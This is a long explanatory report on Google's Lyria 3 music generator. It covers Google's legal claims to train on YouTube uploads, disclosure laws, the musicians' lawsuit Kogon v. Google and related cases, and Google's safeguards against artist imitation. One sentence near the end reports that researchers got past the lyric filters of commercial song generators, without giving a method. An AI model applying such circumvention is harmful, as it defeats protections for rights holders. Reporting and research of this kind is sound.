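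It would leave out music that reached YouTube without its owner's permission. A fan who uploads someone else's album can't license the rights to it, and a singer who uploads a cover version may not own the composition.

The standard terms may also not apply in full to companies that have negotiated their own. Google confirmed to the broadcaster CNBC in June 2025 that it used YouTube videos to train Gemini and the video generator Veo 3. Thubron's *YouTube creators unaware Google uses their videos to train AI* reported that Google said it used only a subset of videos and honoured specific agreements with creators and media companies. A large label could therefore have a contract that keeps its music out of training, a protection that a musician on the standard terms would lack.

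Individual creators couldn't opt out of Google's training, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's AI 'Responsibly'*. YouTube relies on its general terms for that training, but asks creators before it lets other companies train on their videos. YouTube's *Your content and third-party training* describes a setting that lets creators allow all outside AI developers or only selected ones.

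### Partner agreements

YouTube has contracts with record labels, music publishers and distributors, and any of these could include permission to train. Such permission would not cover musicians who have no such contract, directly or through a representative, or whose contracts allow streaming but not training. An independent musician might be covered without knowing it if a distributor agreed to the terms for them.

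The contracts are confidential, so the public evidence consists of announcements and press reports. On 21 August 2023, in the earliest relevant announcement, YouTube published three principles for AI and music, the first of which was to embrace AI responsibly. According to a press release in The Trichordist's *Universal and YouTube Announce AI Music Principles Consistent with Human Artistry Campaign* (2023), it also started an "incubator" with artists, songwriters and producers from Universal Music Group, the largest record company. Neither the principles nor the incubator was a licence, but Google and Universal may have been discussing one. Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube and Universal Music Group partner to develop AI music tools* noted a Financial Times report from the same month about talks between them on licensing artists' voices and melodies for AI-made recordings.

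In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that YouTube was negotiating with the three major labels, Universal, Sony and Warner. The article, which also appeared in The Irish Times as *YouTube seeks record label deals for new AI music tools* (2024), said YouTube had offered lump sums to persuade more artists to let it train on their music, and wanted to sign up "dozens" of them. The deals would not have covered whole catalogues, and each label would have had to encourage its artists to take part. One executive at a large music company said that labels technically held the copyrights but had to "think through how to play it", since many artists strongly opposed AI-made music.

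According to three people familiar with the plans, YouTube needed the labels' content to train its song generators legally. This is the best public evidence that the company did not then think its existing rights were enough to train on the majors' music. The evidence is limited because the sources were anonymous and the planned tools would have imitated popular artists, so some of the money may have been for the use of their voices and names. YouTube confirmed only that it was talking to labels about "other experiments", and the report doesn't show whether the talks led to a deal.

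Universal announced a new agreement with YouTube on 30 October 2025, less than four months before the release of Lyria 3. It covered recorded music and publishing, and so both copyrights in a song. In Music Business Worldwide's *UMG has struck a new YouTube deal that includes 'guardrails' around AI*, Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, said it included "really important guardrails and protection for our artists and writers" concerning AI-generated content.

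Grainge didn't explain what the guardrails were. They could require YouTube to remove imitations of Universal's artists, restrict Google's use of their recordings for training, or both. The public account doesn't mention Lyria or a licence to train. Universal had announced a licensing deal with the song generator Udio within the previous day, which suggests it had little reason to hide a similar one with Google. But the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence, because the contract could contain terms that neither company has discussed.

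Neither Google nor the labels have said that any of these arrangements licenses training for Lyria. Google's partnership with Believe, which gives musicians access to Lyria 3 Pro, doesn't show that the training was licensed, because Google announced the partnership after the model was in use.

Google also holds recordings that rights holders supplied as reference files for Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted music in uploads. The musicians suing Google say there are more than 50 million of these files, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Indie artists sue Google, claiming it mined music from YouTube*. They include full-length recordings with details of the artist and owner, so they would make an unusually well-labelled training set. There is no public evidence that Google used them for Lyria, or that the agreements behind them would allow it.

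### Applicable law

The third ground is the broadest, because the law permits some uses without the owner's agreement. The simplest case is music whose copyright has expired. But a model that can generate modern pop must have been trained on newer recordings, and Google would need either permission or a copyright exception to use those.

In the United States, the main possible legal basis is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without permission. It could cover almost any recording, including those of artists who object. But nobody knows yet whether it covers training a music generator. Music Business Worldwide, in *The EU AI Act's rules on AI content labeling and training* (2026), expects no ruling on this before 2027 in the labels' lawsuits against Suno and Udio. If Google is relying on fair use, its claim of a right is partly a prediction about what judges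 will decide.

European Union law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. If rights holders opt out in a machine-readable form, developers need a licence. Sony Music and Warner Music have written to AI companies to withdraw consent for training. GEMA, the German collecting society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers, has opted out for its members, according to its *AI lawsuit*. The European exception would therefore not cover much of the best-known commercial music.

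A German court has since interpreted the exception narrowly, ruling for GEMA against Suno on 31 July 2026 in a case about six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* (2026) explains that the court divided the process into two phases. The court held that the exception covers the first, in which a developer extracts recordings and converts them into a form a computer can analyse, but not the second if the model memorises songs so well that it can reproduce them. GEMA had prompted Suno with each song's lyrics, title and a description of its style, but no melody, and Suno had returned recognisable parts of the originals.

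For Lyria 3, the outcome under this test would depend on how much the model memorises. Google published its measurements of memorisation in MusicLM, but the Lyria 3 model card contains none.

The exception applies only to works that the developer could lawfully access, and Google might meet that condition more easily than Suno because it runs YouTube and already stores the files. The Munich court found that Suno had bypassed a technical protection to download songs from YouTube. The ruling is not final, and Suno has said it is considering an appeal. The court also rejected Suno's fair use defence under American law, but American judges don't have to follow that ruling.

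### What Google has acknowledged

In the Lyria 3 model card, Google DeepMind describes the training material only as "audio data" and doesn't mention YouTube or licences. The card says filtering the data helped improve its "compliance", but doesn't specify which rules.

Google's researchers used to disclose more about their training data. According to Music Business Worldwide, the musicians' complaint cites a 2022 paper in which Google researchers collected about 50 million internet music videos and took a 30-second clip from each. After filtering, they had roughly 44 million clips, or nearly 370,000 hours of music. The MusicLM paper also gave the size of its training set. According to the complaint, neither paper mentions a licence or names a rights holder who gave permission. Both papers concern earlier systems, so they can't establish what Lyria 3 was trained on, but they show that Google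 could build a training set from online videos.

In June 2026 The Verge asked Google whether it had trained Lyria 3 on YouTube videos, and Google declined to comment. O'Brien (2026), in *Google won't just admit it's feeding YouTube creators to its music AI*, thought it safe to assume that it had. He pointed to an April 2024 interview in which YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said Google might use "some portion" of YouTube's videos to train models such as Gemini. Later that year YouTube wrote in a blog post that it used uploads to improve products across YouTube and Google, including through AI. Google then confirmed to CNBC that it had used YouTube videos to train Gemini and Veo.

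O'Brien's inference is reasonable. YouTube is an obvious source of music for Google, which lists its terms of service first among its grounds for using the data and has trained other models on the site's videos. But a few large companies control much of the music, and Google may have treated their recordings differently from ordinary videos. Its refusal to comment is also weak evidence, since companies often decline to answer questions about ongoing lawsuits.

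### California's disclosure law

A California law known as AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to publish information about their training data since 1 January 2026. *Civil Code section 3111* covers systems released since the start of 2022 that are available to people in the state, free or paid. Developers must post the documentation on their website before they release a system or a substantial modification of one. Lyria 3 and Lyria 3 Pro both appear to be covered.

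Davis+Gilbert's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect* (2026) lists what the documentation must contain. The Lyria 3 model card includes little of it:

| Information the law requires | What the model card gives |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Nothing |
| Amount of data | Nothing |
| Types of data | Audio with text captions |
| Whether the data includes copyrighted works | Nothing |
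| Whether the developer bought or licensed it | Nothing |
| Whether it includes personal information | Nothing |
| Cleaning and processing | Removal of duplicates, safety and quality filters |
| Dates of collection and first use | Nothing |
| Use of AI-generated data | Nothing |

Google could publish the missing details elsewhere. Davis+Gilbert report that Google had posted documentation under the law by 1 January, seven weeks before it released Lyria 3. It is unclear whether Google has added anything about Lyria since.

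Even a document that complied with the law might not help musicians much. The law requires only a "high-level summary", and Google could name YouTube as a source without naming any artists. OpenAI's disclosure is a short summary, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), and Goodwin expects other developers to follow the early examples. The law sets no specific penalty for ignoring it, and Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged it in court as unconstitutional.

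Even so, outsiders could begin to tell how much Google relied on each of its three grounds from two of the required answers: whether the training set contained copyrighted works, and whether Google had bought or licensed them.

### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content, but only for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

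Lyria 3 may fall outside the rule. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a rough two-part test. The developer must have used more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations to train the model, and the model must be able to generate language, or generate images or video from text. Singing counts as language. But the guidelines give the example of a model that generates music "based on text prompts including lyrics", which isn't a general-purpose model if music is all it does well, even if it passes both parts of the test.

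Two lawyers, Santalu and Belitz (2025), read this example more narrowly in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, as describing a model whose users must supply the lyrics. Lyria 3 can write its own, so on their reading the example doesn't settle its status. Google could reasonably reply that writing lyrics is part of making a song, and that a separate language model may write them. The exclusion probably applies to Lyria 3, but the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

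Google doesn't appear to have published a training data summary for Lyria. *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), by AIAL, a research lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 summaries the lab found, including Google's for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4. It also lists 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, should have a summary but don't. Fourteen of these are Google's, including Veo 3.1. Neither list includes Lyria, Suno or Udio, which fits the view that the duty to publish one doesn't extend to models that only make music.

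The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) prescribes the form for these summaries. The form has separate sections for data licensed from rights holders, data from users of the developer's other services, and data collected from the web. These correspond roughly to the partner agreements, terms of service and applicable law in Google's claim. A completed form for Lyria would show which of them Google had used, and the approximate number of hours of audio.

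Google's summary for Gemini suggests that the answers could still be vague. *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes Gemini 3 Pro's audio data as including speech and sound effects. Google says in it that it trains on data from users of its products, such as chats with Gemini, in line with its terms of service. The summary never names YouTube, although Google had told CNBC a year earlier that it trained Gemini on YouTube videos. AIAL graded the document C+ for transparency and C for usefulness.

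A coalition that includes IFPI, which represents record companies worldwide, had warned in 2025 that the template would not provide "sufficient" transparency. Publishing a summary also wouldn't give Google a right to use the music. A Munich court rejected Suno's argument that a developer who publishes one has met all its copyright obligations. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that the summary is meant to help rights holders enforce their rights, and that the developer may still need a licence.

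### Consent, payment and sources

Google's March statement is consistent with at least two different accounts of the training. Google might have paid labels for recordings under contracts that expressly allowed training. Or it might have used millions of YouTube uploads without telling the musicians, relying on terms they accepted before Lyria existed. In the second case, the statement would be true only if those terms or a copyright exception permit such training.

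In the statement, Google claims a legal right in both cases. It doesn't say that the musicians knew about the training, specifically agreed to it or were paid for it, and they can't tell from the statement whether their own songs were in the training data. Google hasn't answered that question in court either. Its lawyers called the musicians' belief that it had trained on their works an "unsupported hypothesis", and argued that YouTube's terms would have allowed it anyway.

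## Does uploading a song to YouTube license it for AI training?

In *Kogon v. Google*, the independent musicians' lawsuit over Lyria 3, Google argued that uploading a song to YouTube licenses it for AI training. No court appears to have decided the question by early December 2026. The licence in YouTube's terms allows the kind of copying that training requires, but the musicians dispute that it allows copying for training. They also dispute that Google can show they granted the licence.

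### The musicians and their claims

Ten musicians and a band's company sued Google in federal court in Illinois on 6 March 2026 (case 26-cv-2582), hoping to represent a much larger class of musicians. The *Complaint* (2026), by their lawyers at Loevy & Loevy, sets out the case. Sam Kogon, the first-named plaintiff, is a singer and songwriter from New York. David Woulard is a Chicago firefighter who sings in an R&B band, and Magnus Fiennes composed the score for the BBC series *Death in Paradise*. All but one of the plaintiffs had already sued Suno and Udio, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists' Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit*.

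The musicians sued 19 days before Google released Lyria 3 Pro, so their complaint covers the 30-second version of Lyria 3, earlier Lyria models and related products such as ProducerAI. Kimbarovsky and Schapiro's *Joint Initial Status Report* (2026), which the two sides filed in late May, doesn't include Lyria 3 Pro in its list of products either. The outcome could still affect Lyria 3 Pro, because Google DeepMind describes the training of both versions in one model card and the musicians want the court to stop Google from using their songs in any of its music generators.

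The complaint contains 16 claims, and these are the main ones:

| Claim | What the musicians allege | Money they seek |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Google copied their recordings, compositions and lyrics to train its models | Up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful |
| Removal of copyright information | Google stripped out artist names, song titles and ownership details | $2,500 to $25,000 per violation |
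| Circumvention | Google bypassed technical protections on other companies' platforms | $200 to $2,500 per act |
| False endorsement | Listeners may think an artist approved a song that someone generated using the artist's name | Google's profits and the musicians' losses |
| Illinois voiceprint law | Google extracted measurements of their voices without written consent | $1,000 per negligent violation, $5,000 if intentional or reckless |

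The musicians also want Google to destroy its copies of their songs and, if that isn't enough to end the infringement, to delete or modify the model weights "derived from Plaintiffs' works". Removing the influence of individual songs from the weights would be hard. Training on each recording slightly changes a great many weights, and later recordings change them again, so no identifiable group of weights belongs to one musician. Google might have to retrain the model without the songs. The same could apply to Lyria 3.5 if Google built it from Lyria 3 or trained it on the same recordings. But the complaint asks for deletion only "to the extent necessary", so a judge who found infringement could choose a milder remedy.

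### The evidence about the training data

In its first paragraph, the complaint accuses Google of copying "at least 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music". The two numbers come from different datasets. Google researchers collected the 44 million clips for MuLan, a 2022 system that matches music with text, and the 280,000 hours for MusicLM.

| | MuLan (2022) | MusicLM (2023) | Complaint's opening figure |
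|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | about 44 million | 5 million | 44 million |
| Hours | nearly 370,000 | 280,000 | 280,000 |
| Average clip length | 30 seconds | 3 minutes 22 seconds | 23 seconds |

The last row shows the mismatch. If 44 million clips lasted 280,000 hours, they would average 23 seconds, but every MuLan clip was 30 seconds long. The error doesn't exaggerate the scale, since MuLan's clips alone total more than 280,000 hours, and the lawyers give each dataset's figures correctly later in the complaint. Adding the two datasets' figures together could also count some recordings twice, because the same recordings may be in both.

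A bigger problem for the musicians is that neither paper documents the data for Lyria 3. MuLan matches words with sounds and doesn't generate music. Its developers trained it on clips paired with titles, tags, descriptions, comments and the names of 171 million playlists. Google then used MuLan to train MusicLM on recordings that had no captions. According to the Lyria 3 model card, Google DeepMind did use captions for that model, so at least part of the process had changed by 2026.

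The musicians allege that Google kept the copies it made for the first Lyria and reused them for Lyria 2 and Lyria 3. They make this claim "on information and belief", a phrase American lawyers use for things their clients believe but can't yet prove.

The complaint also points to AudioSet, Google's public index of labelled ten-second sounds from more than two million YouTube videos, over a million of which have the label "Music". Google therefore had the tools to extract music from YouTube on a large scale. The complaint also cites a January 2024 Billboard report, based on four sources, that Google had trained on major-label recordings before it asked the labels for permission. The report is more damaging because it concerns actual training, but it came out two years before Lyria 3 and doesn't mention these musicians.

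The lawyers also compare Lyria 3 with Magenta RealTime, which Google trained on stock music. They argue that Lyria 3's better vocals show what Google gained from copyrighted songs. The comparison is weak evidence because Magenta RealTime has a different design and is meant for live playing, and its developers weren't trying to match a commercial song generator.

The link to the musicians' own songs is that the songs were on YouTube while Google was building its datasets. In another case with a similar gap, California judge Eumi Lee dismissed claims about ten Google AI models because the plaintiffs hadn't connected their works to those models, Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported. She let some other infringement claims proceed.

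Google knows whether it used the songs, and the musicians could find out through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. In May, Google planned to ask the court to postpone discovery until it had ruled on whether to dismiss the case. If the court agreed, the musicians would have to defeat Google's licence argument before learning what was in the training data.

### Google's licence argument

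Google asked the court on 8 June to dismiss the entire case. At this stage, a judge generally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether Google would have broken the law. Google argues that it wouldn't have, because a copyright owner who has licensed a use can't sue over it.

The 2019 version of YouTube's terms gives YouTube and its "Affiliates" a worldwide, non-exclusive and royalty-free licence to use what people upload. Musicians keep their copyright and can license the same song to others, but YouTube doesn't have to pay for this permission. The licence expressly includes the right to reproduce and distribute the content and to prepare derivative works (new works based on existing ones). Adding a song to a training set involves reproducing it, so the list of permitted acts seems to cover training. It is less clear whether the licence allows those acts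 for the purpose of training AI.

"Affiliates" are the other companies in Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, and the terms specifically include Google. The musicians' own complaint helps Google on this point, because their lawyers note that YouTube's terms identify Google as the provider of the service. The lawyers mention this to show how much control Google has over the music business.

Google says the wording has changed only slightly. The 2008 version covered "User Submissions" and the 2012 version "Content", and both allowed use in connection with the business of YouTube and its affiliates. The older versions could matter because some of the music is old. Michael Mell, a producer from Atlanta, released albums in 2006 and 2010, and Kogon's first album came out in 2015. Google also says that people who accepted the earlier terms agreed to accept later revisions.

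Google cites two cases in which courts relied on YouTube's terms to dismiss claims, including a 2022 decision about the same licence wording. It doesn't describe either as a case about AI training, so how much they help Google depends on whether training is the same kind of use. Google has also used a licence defence before, against the musician Maria Schneider. *YouTube, LLC and Google LLC's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2022), filed in that case, starts its legal argument with YouTube's "multiple" licences.

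### The purposes the licence covers

The musicians filed their reply in late June. According to MLex's *Musicians defend US claims against Google over YouTube uploads* (2026), they argued that the terms allow use "in connection with the service", and that this doesn't include training a competing music generator and selling access to it. Someone who uploads a song clearly permits YouTube to store it, convert it to other formats and play it to the public, none of which requires Lyria.

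Google instead emphasises the word "business". When it quotes the 2008 and 2012 versions, it leaves out some words between "in connection with" and "YouTube's … business", which presumably refer to the website or service. If the licence mentions both the service and the business, the judge has to decide whether "business" extends the licence beyond running and promoting YouTube.

On a very broad reading, the licence would have almost no limits. Google could presumably use an uploaded song in an advert for its phones without paying the musician, since selling phones is part of its business. A judge might doubt that musicians agreed to this by putting a song on YouTube. But courts often enforce broad wording as written, even if one side later regrets accepting it. In its last known filing, in July, Google argued that the musicians were trying to narrow the licence artificially, against its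 plain terms, according to MLex's *Google files reply for dismissing musicians' US copyright claims over YouTube uploads* (2026).

The judge could also distinguish between Google's products. Dream Track makes soundtracks for YouTube Shorts, so training a model for it is arguably connected with YouTube's service. Selling songs to software developers for $0.08 each has much less to do with YouTube. But Google uses Lyria 3 for both, so it would be hard to say that the licence covered the training for one but not the other.

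Another issue is what uploaders could have foreseen. In their complaint, the plaintiffs say artists expected YouTube to host, promote and earn money from their music, not use it as "raw material for a competing product". This is convincing for someone who uploaded a song in 2008, when no company sold a service that turned prompts into finished songs, but less so for recent releases. Google confirmed in June 2025 that it trained other AI models on YouTube videos. Directrix, a Chicago band whose four members are among the plaintiffs, released five songs that July, and Kogon released a single in September.

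Google could reply that a general permission to "use" content doesn't have to list every future technology, so it doesn't matter what uploaders foresaw. The musicians could point out that YouTube gives creators a setting to allow or refuse training by other companies. The licence is sublicensable, so if it covers training, YouTube could apparently let those companies train on uploads without asking. The setting therefore suggests that YouTube sees a difference between permission to show a video and permission to train on it, though Google might call the setting a courtesy.

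### Who uploaded the songs

Even a very broad licence helps Google only if someone with the right to grant it did so. Google says the plaintiffs uploaded their audio files directly and cites the complaint as proof. But the passages it cites mostly describe the music as "commercially distributed" on platforms including YouTube, which doesn't establish who uploaded it.

Directrix delivers its songs to YouTube and other services through a distributor, EmuBands. Fiennes says that every episode of *Freefonix*, a children's series for which he co-wrote more than 80 songs, is on YouTube, but he doesn't say who uploaded the episodes. In the complaint, the plaintiffs leave YouTube off the list of platforms that carry Mell's music, but later say that all their works were available there.

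A distributor may have its own contract with YouTube, with different terms. The musicians may also have allowed the distributor to deliver their songs for streaming but not to license them for training. If so, the distributor couldn't give Google a right it didn't have, and Google would need to show that the musicians had authorised the distributor to accept broader terms or had accepted YouTube's terms themselves.

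According to MLex's summary of their June reply, the musicians dispute that they personally uploaded the works, accepted the versions of the terms that Google relies on, had authority to act for every rights owner, or granted training rights for each work. The summary doesn't make clear whether they denied these things outright or argued that Google hadn't established them. The second argument might be enough at this stage, when a judge can read YouTube's terms but normally can't settle a dispute about who accepted them. The two sides had already listed this as a major factual issue in their May status report.

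The musicians cite the presence of their songs on YouTube as evidence that Google trained on them, but Google cites it as evidence that they granted a licence. The musicians' position is consistent only if someone else uploaded the songs or the licence doesn't cover training. In its July filing, Google said the musicians did not dispute that they had chosen to distribute their music on YouTube under its terms.

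Differences in who uploaded each song could also make a class action harder. A court generally allows a class action for damages only if the questions that class members share outweigh the individual ones. If the court had to check how each song reached YouTube and which terms applied, Google could argue that every musician needs a separate case. Musicians could avoid this problem by arguing that the licence never covers training, because that argument would apply to everyone who accepted the same wording.

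### Google's arguments on the other claims

The plaintiffs' central claims are that Google itself infringed copyright by copying songs. For six of the 11 plaintiffs, Google's motion gives only the licence as a ground for dismissing these claims, so the claims will probably go ahead if that argument fails. Google says the other five, Mell and the members of Directrix, can't sue for copyright infringement because they hadn't registered their works before the case began, which American law requires. Their lawyers wrote in the complaint's list of works that the five had applied or would promptly apply for registration.

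The complaint doesn't identify any Lyria song that copies a plaintiff's work, and many of Google's other arguments rely on this omission. It matters most for the claim that Google is responsible when its users make infringing songs.

The US Supreme Court made that kind of claim harder to win on 25 March 2026, the day Google released Lyria 3 Pro. In *Cox v. Sony*, a case between an internet provider and the music industry, the court ruled that a service provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or designed its service for it. Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Cox' Pivot Moots Publishers' Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026) described the ruling as tightening liability. Google argues that the musicians, who sued before the decision, allege neither kind of intent.

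*Cox* doesn't protect a company from liability for its own copying, so it has little bearing on the training claims. Those claims also don't require an infringing output, because the alleged infringement took place when Google made the copies.

Even a generated song that closely resembled a plaintiff's recording might not infringe the copyright in that recording. American law lets people imitate a recording as long as they don't duplicate its actual sounds, which is why a band can copy another band's guitar tone. But the imitation could infringe the copyright in the composition if it used the same melody or lyrics. The musicians would have a better chance with an output that reproduced one of their tunes than with one that only sounded like them.

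On the removal of copyright information, Google says the musicians haven't specified what information was in which file. It also argues that the law covers only identical copies, whereas the complaint describes short clips that Google converted into tokens. On circumvention, Google says it had no reason to break into files that it already hosted. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, which alleges that Google bypassed protections on other companies' platforms but doesn't name any tool it used to do so.

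Google also argues that the musicians aren't well known enough for a false endorsement claim, because listeners who don't recognise an artist's voice are unlikely to think the artist approved the song. This defence would be much less useful against a claim by a famous musician.

Google concedes that the YouTube licence doesn't itself cover the voiceprint claim. The Illinois law requires a specific written release before a company collects biometric information, and general terms of service don't provide one. Google argues instead that federal copyright law overrides the Illinois claim because the claim is really about the use of recordings. It also says the musicians haven't shown that it made any voiceprints.

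The musicians' case on voiceprints is mainly an inference. They say Google "could not have built" such realistic singing without extracting the features of real voices. But a model can learn what baritones have in common without storing a measurement that identifies any one singer. The musicians also cite ProducerAI's privacy notice, which says its models may extract a voiceprint from a vocal recording. Google says this refers to recordings that ProducerAI's users upload, so it isn't evidence about Lyria's training.

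The judge, Sunil Harjani, has rejected a similar inference before. In a 2024 case against X, formerly Twitter, the plaintiff argued that software which created a unique code for each photo must have scanned people's faces. Harjani dismissed the claim because the code could represent the whole photo rather than the faces in particular. Google says the same reasoning applies to Lyria.

### Fair use and music training

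Complete Music Update pointed out that Google left fair use out of its motion, but Google listed it among its planned defences in the May status report. Google could therefore lose the licence argument and still win the case. The licence argument has a tactical advantage because it could end most of the case before Google has to reveal its training data. A fair use ruling usually requires more evidence about what a company copied and how the copying affected the market.

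American judges consider four factors when deciding whether a use is fair: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on its market. The second and third probably favour the musicians. Songs are creative works, which get stronger protection than factual ones, and the complaint alleges that Google copied them in full.

The two sides are likely to argue most about the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. Google's lawyers call Lyria a "transformative tool". In fair use law, a use is transformative if it gives the original a new purpose or character. Google can argue that it copied songs to learn general patterns, not so that people could listen to them. The musicians can answer that Lyria produces more music, which people use for the same things as the original songs.

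Fiennes and Kogon, two of the musicians, earn money from sync licensing, in which a customer pays to use a song in a film, advert or game. The musicians warned in their complaint that even 30-second tracks could compete for this work. Less than three weeks later, Google suggested using Lyria 3 Pro for custom game soundtracks. That helps show that the markets overlap, but the musicians would also need evidence that they had lost work. Google could argue that any losses don't count if the new songs don't copy the musicians' own, since copyright doesn't protect musicians from competition in general.

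In the closest American dispute in the available reports, music publishers have sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, for training on song lyrics rather than sound. At a hearing in October 2026, the judge seemed open to Anthropic's fair use defence and said that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing, she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the types of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

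In November, a California judge dismissed publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive over lyrics from more than 20,000 songs. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* noted that the publishers could amend their complaint. This suggests the judge found fault with the complaint and did not rule that the training was lawful.

These disputes could influence the Google case, especially on the lyrics that the musicians say Google copied, but they are less relevant to the recordings. The musicians could have a stronger argument about competition than the lyric publishers do, because a music generator mainly makes music, while a chatbot trained on lyrics can also write emails and computer code.

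### The German ruling against Suno

The Munich case that GEMA won against Suno on 31 July 2026 concerned a music generator, unlike the American lyrics dispute. The court objected to memorisation, not to all training, although *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) presented the decision as meaning that AI models can't legally steal human music.

GEMA had much better evidence than the musicians suing Google, because it could point to outputs that resembled specific songs. GEMA used the songs' lyrics as prompts, and Google's filters block copyrighted lyrics, so the test could be hard to repeat on Lyria 3. A blocked prompt wouldn't show whether the model had memorised the song, since the filter works separately from the model's weights.

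Running YouTube may help Google show that it had lawful access to the songs, but access wouldn't excuse memorisation under the court's reasoning. Google would still need a licence for any song its model could reproduce.

YouTube's terms might provide that licence for some songs but not others. A songwriter who has transferred the relevant rights to a collecting society may no longer be able to license them by uploading a song. YouTube's terms could then cover the recording but not the composition, and GEMA's case was about compositions.

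### The case against ByteDance

A California case concerns AI training on YouTube videos by a company other than Google. Creators accuse ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, of scraping millions of videos from the site to train AI video generators. In October 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. The judge found it plausible that ByteDance had harmed the creators and bypassed at least some of YouTube's technical protections.

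The finding on harm could help the musicians somewhat, because Google says they haven't described any concrete injury. The finding on technical protections is less useful to them, since Google doesn't need to bypass the protections on its own site. If the creators beat ByteDance and Google wins in Illinois, Google could train on uploaded songs for free, while its competitors would need permission to use the same files.

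## What stops it from copying artists or passing as human work?

Google's three main safeguards for Lyria 3 Pro are treating an artist's name in a prompt as loose guidance, comparing finished songs with existing content, and adding an inaudible watermark called SynthID to every track. Google's public descriptions include no success rates, so most of the evidence on how well such safeguards work comes from tests of other systems.

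### Prompts that name an artist

In its launch post for Lyria 3 Pro, Google wrote that the model treats a musician's name in a prompt as "broad inspiration". Google was more specific in its February post for Lyria 3, promising a track with "a similar style or mood". The name therefore still influences the song but isn't supposed to produce the musician's voice.

A song can resemble an artist's work in several ways. It can imitate the artist's voice, so that listeners think they are hearing that singer. It can imitate the artist's style, with similar rhythms, harmonies, instruments and production but perhaps a very different singer. It can reproduce the sounds of a released recording. It can also copy a melody or lyrics without sounding anything like the original performance.

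Dream Track imitated Charli XCX's voice with her agreement, but naming her in a Lyria 3 Pro prompt should produce electronic pop with a different singer. A singer's style is hard to separate from their voice, though, because phrasing, accent and vocal effects are part of both.

Google also wrote that Lyria 3 and Gemini "do not mimic artists", but nobody appears to have published a test of this. Researchers could generate songs from prompts with and without an artist's name and ask listeners whether they recognise the artist.

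The most relevant evidence comes from ACE-Step 1.5, an open song generator. In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) gave it the lyrics of 2,000 songs by 100 popular artists, with any mention of the artists' own names disguised and no description of the music. They then trained a simple classifier to guess from the generated audio which artist's lyrics the model had received.

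The classifier was right for 10.9 per cent of the songs, compared with 1 per cent for random guessing and 44.9 per cent for the classifier on the original recordings. Genre alone doesn't explain the result. Among 20 rock artists, for example, it was right 20.8 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

Lyrics alone can apparently make a song resemble an artist's work, so a filter that checks only for names would miss some resemblances. But the effect was weak, and the test involved no listeners. The classifier may have detected an artist's usual mood or subgenre rather than anything like a voice. According to Vohra and colleagues, earlier tests of artist imitation were much smaller, with fewer than 50 songs each.

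Google's filters block copyrighted lyrics, which should make this kind of resemblance less likely in Lyria 3 Pro. But Modrzejewski and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers got past the lyric filters of commercial song generators.

### Comparing finished songs with existing music

Google checks Lyria's output against existing content, but admitted in February that its approach "might not be foolproof". It hasn't explained what technique it uses, which recordings it checks against, or what happens to a song that matches one. YouTube's Content ID would be an obvious starting point, but Google hasn't confirmed using it.

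The standard way to recognise a recording is audio fingerprinting, which Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content*, a study for the European Commission. Software first turns the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It then finds the peaks, the points with more energy than their surroundings, and turns the relative positions of small groups of peaks into short codes, which form the fingerprint. To identify an unknown track, the software looks up its codes in a database of known recordings. If many of the codes match one recording in the same order and with the same spacing, the track is probably that recording.

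Fingerprinting works well for near-copies because the strongest frequency peaks usually survive compression or background noise. A new performance of the same melody is harder to match. Moving a tune up by two semitones raises every frequency by about 12 per cent, so a peak at 440 Hz moves to 494 Hz. A different tempo changes the spacing of the peaks, and a different instrument changes which peaks are strongest. The two fingerprints might therefore have little in common, even though a listener would recognise the tune immediately.

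That is a serious limitation for a music generator, because a model that has memorised a song may produce something closer to a cover version than to a copy of the file. Version identification software looks for the same composition in different performances, but it has to accept looser matches, which makes false alarms more likely.

False matches become a bigger problem as the database grows. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) write in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that a service with millions of files needs a false-match rate of one in ten million comparisons or lower. Even at that rate, checking a song against 50 million recordings would produce an average of five false matches. The musicians suing Google allege that Content ID has roughly that many reference files. Google would need a stricter threshold, which would miss more real resemblances.

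### How often music models reproduce their training data

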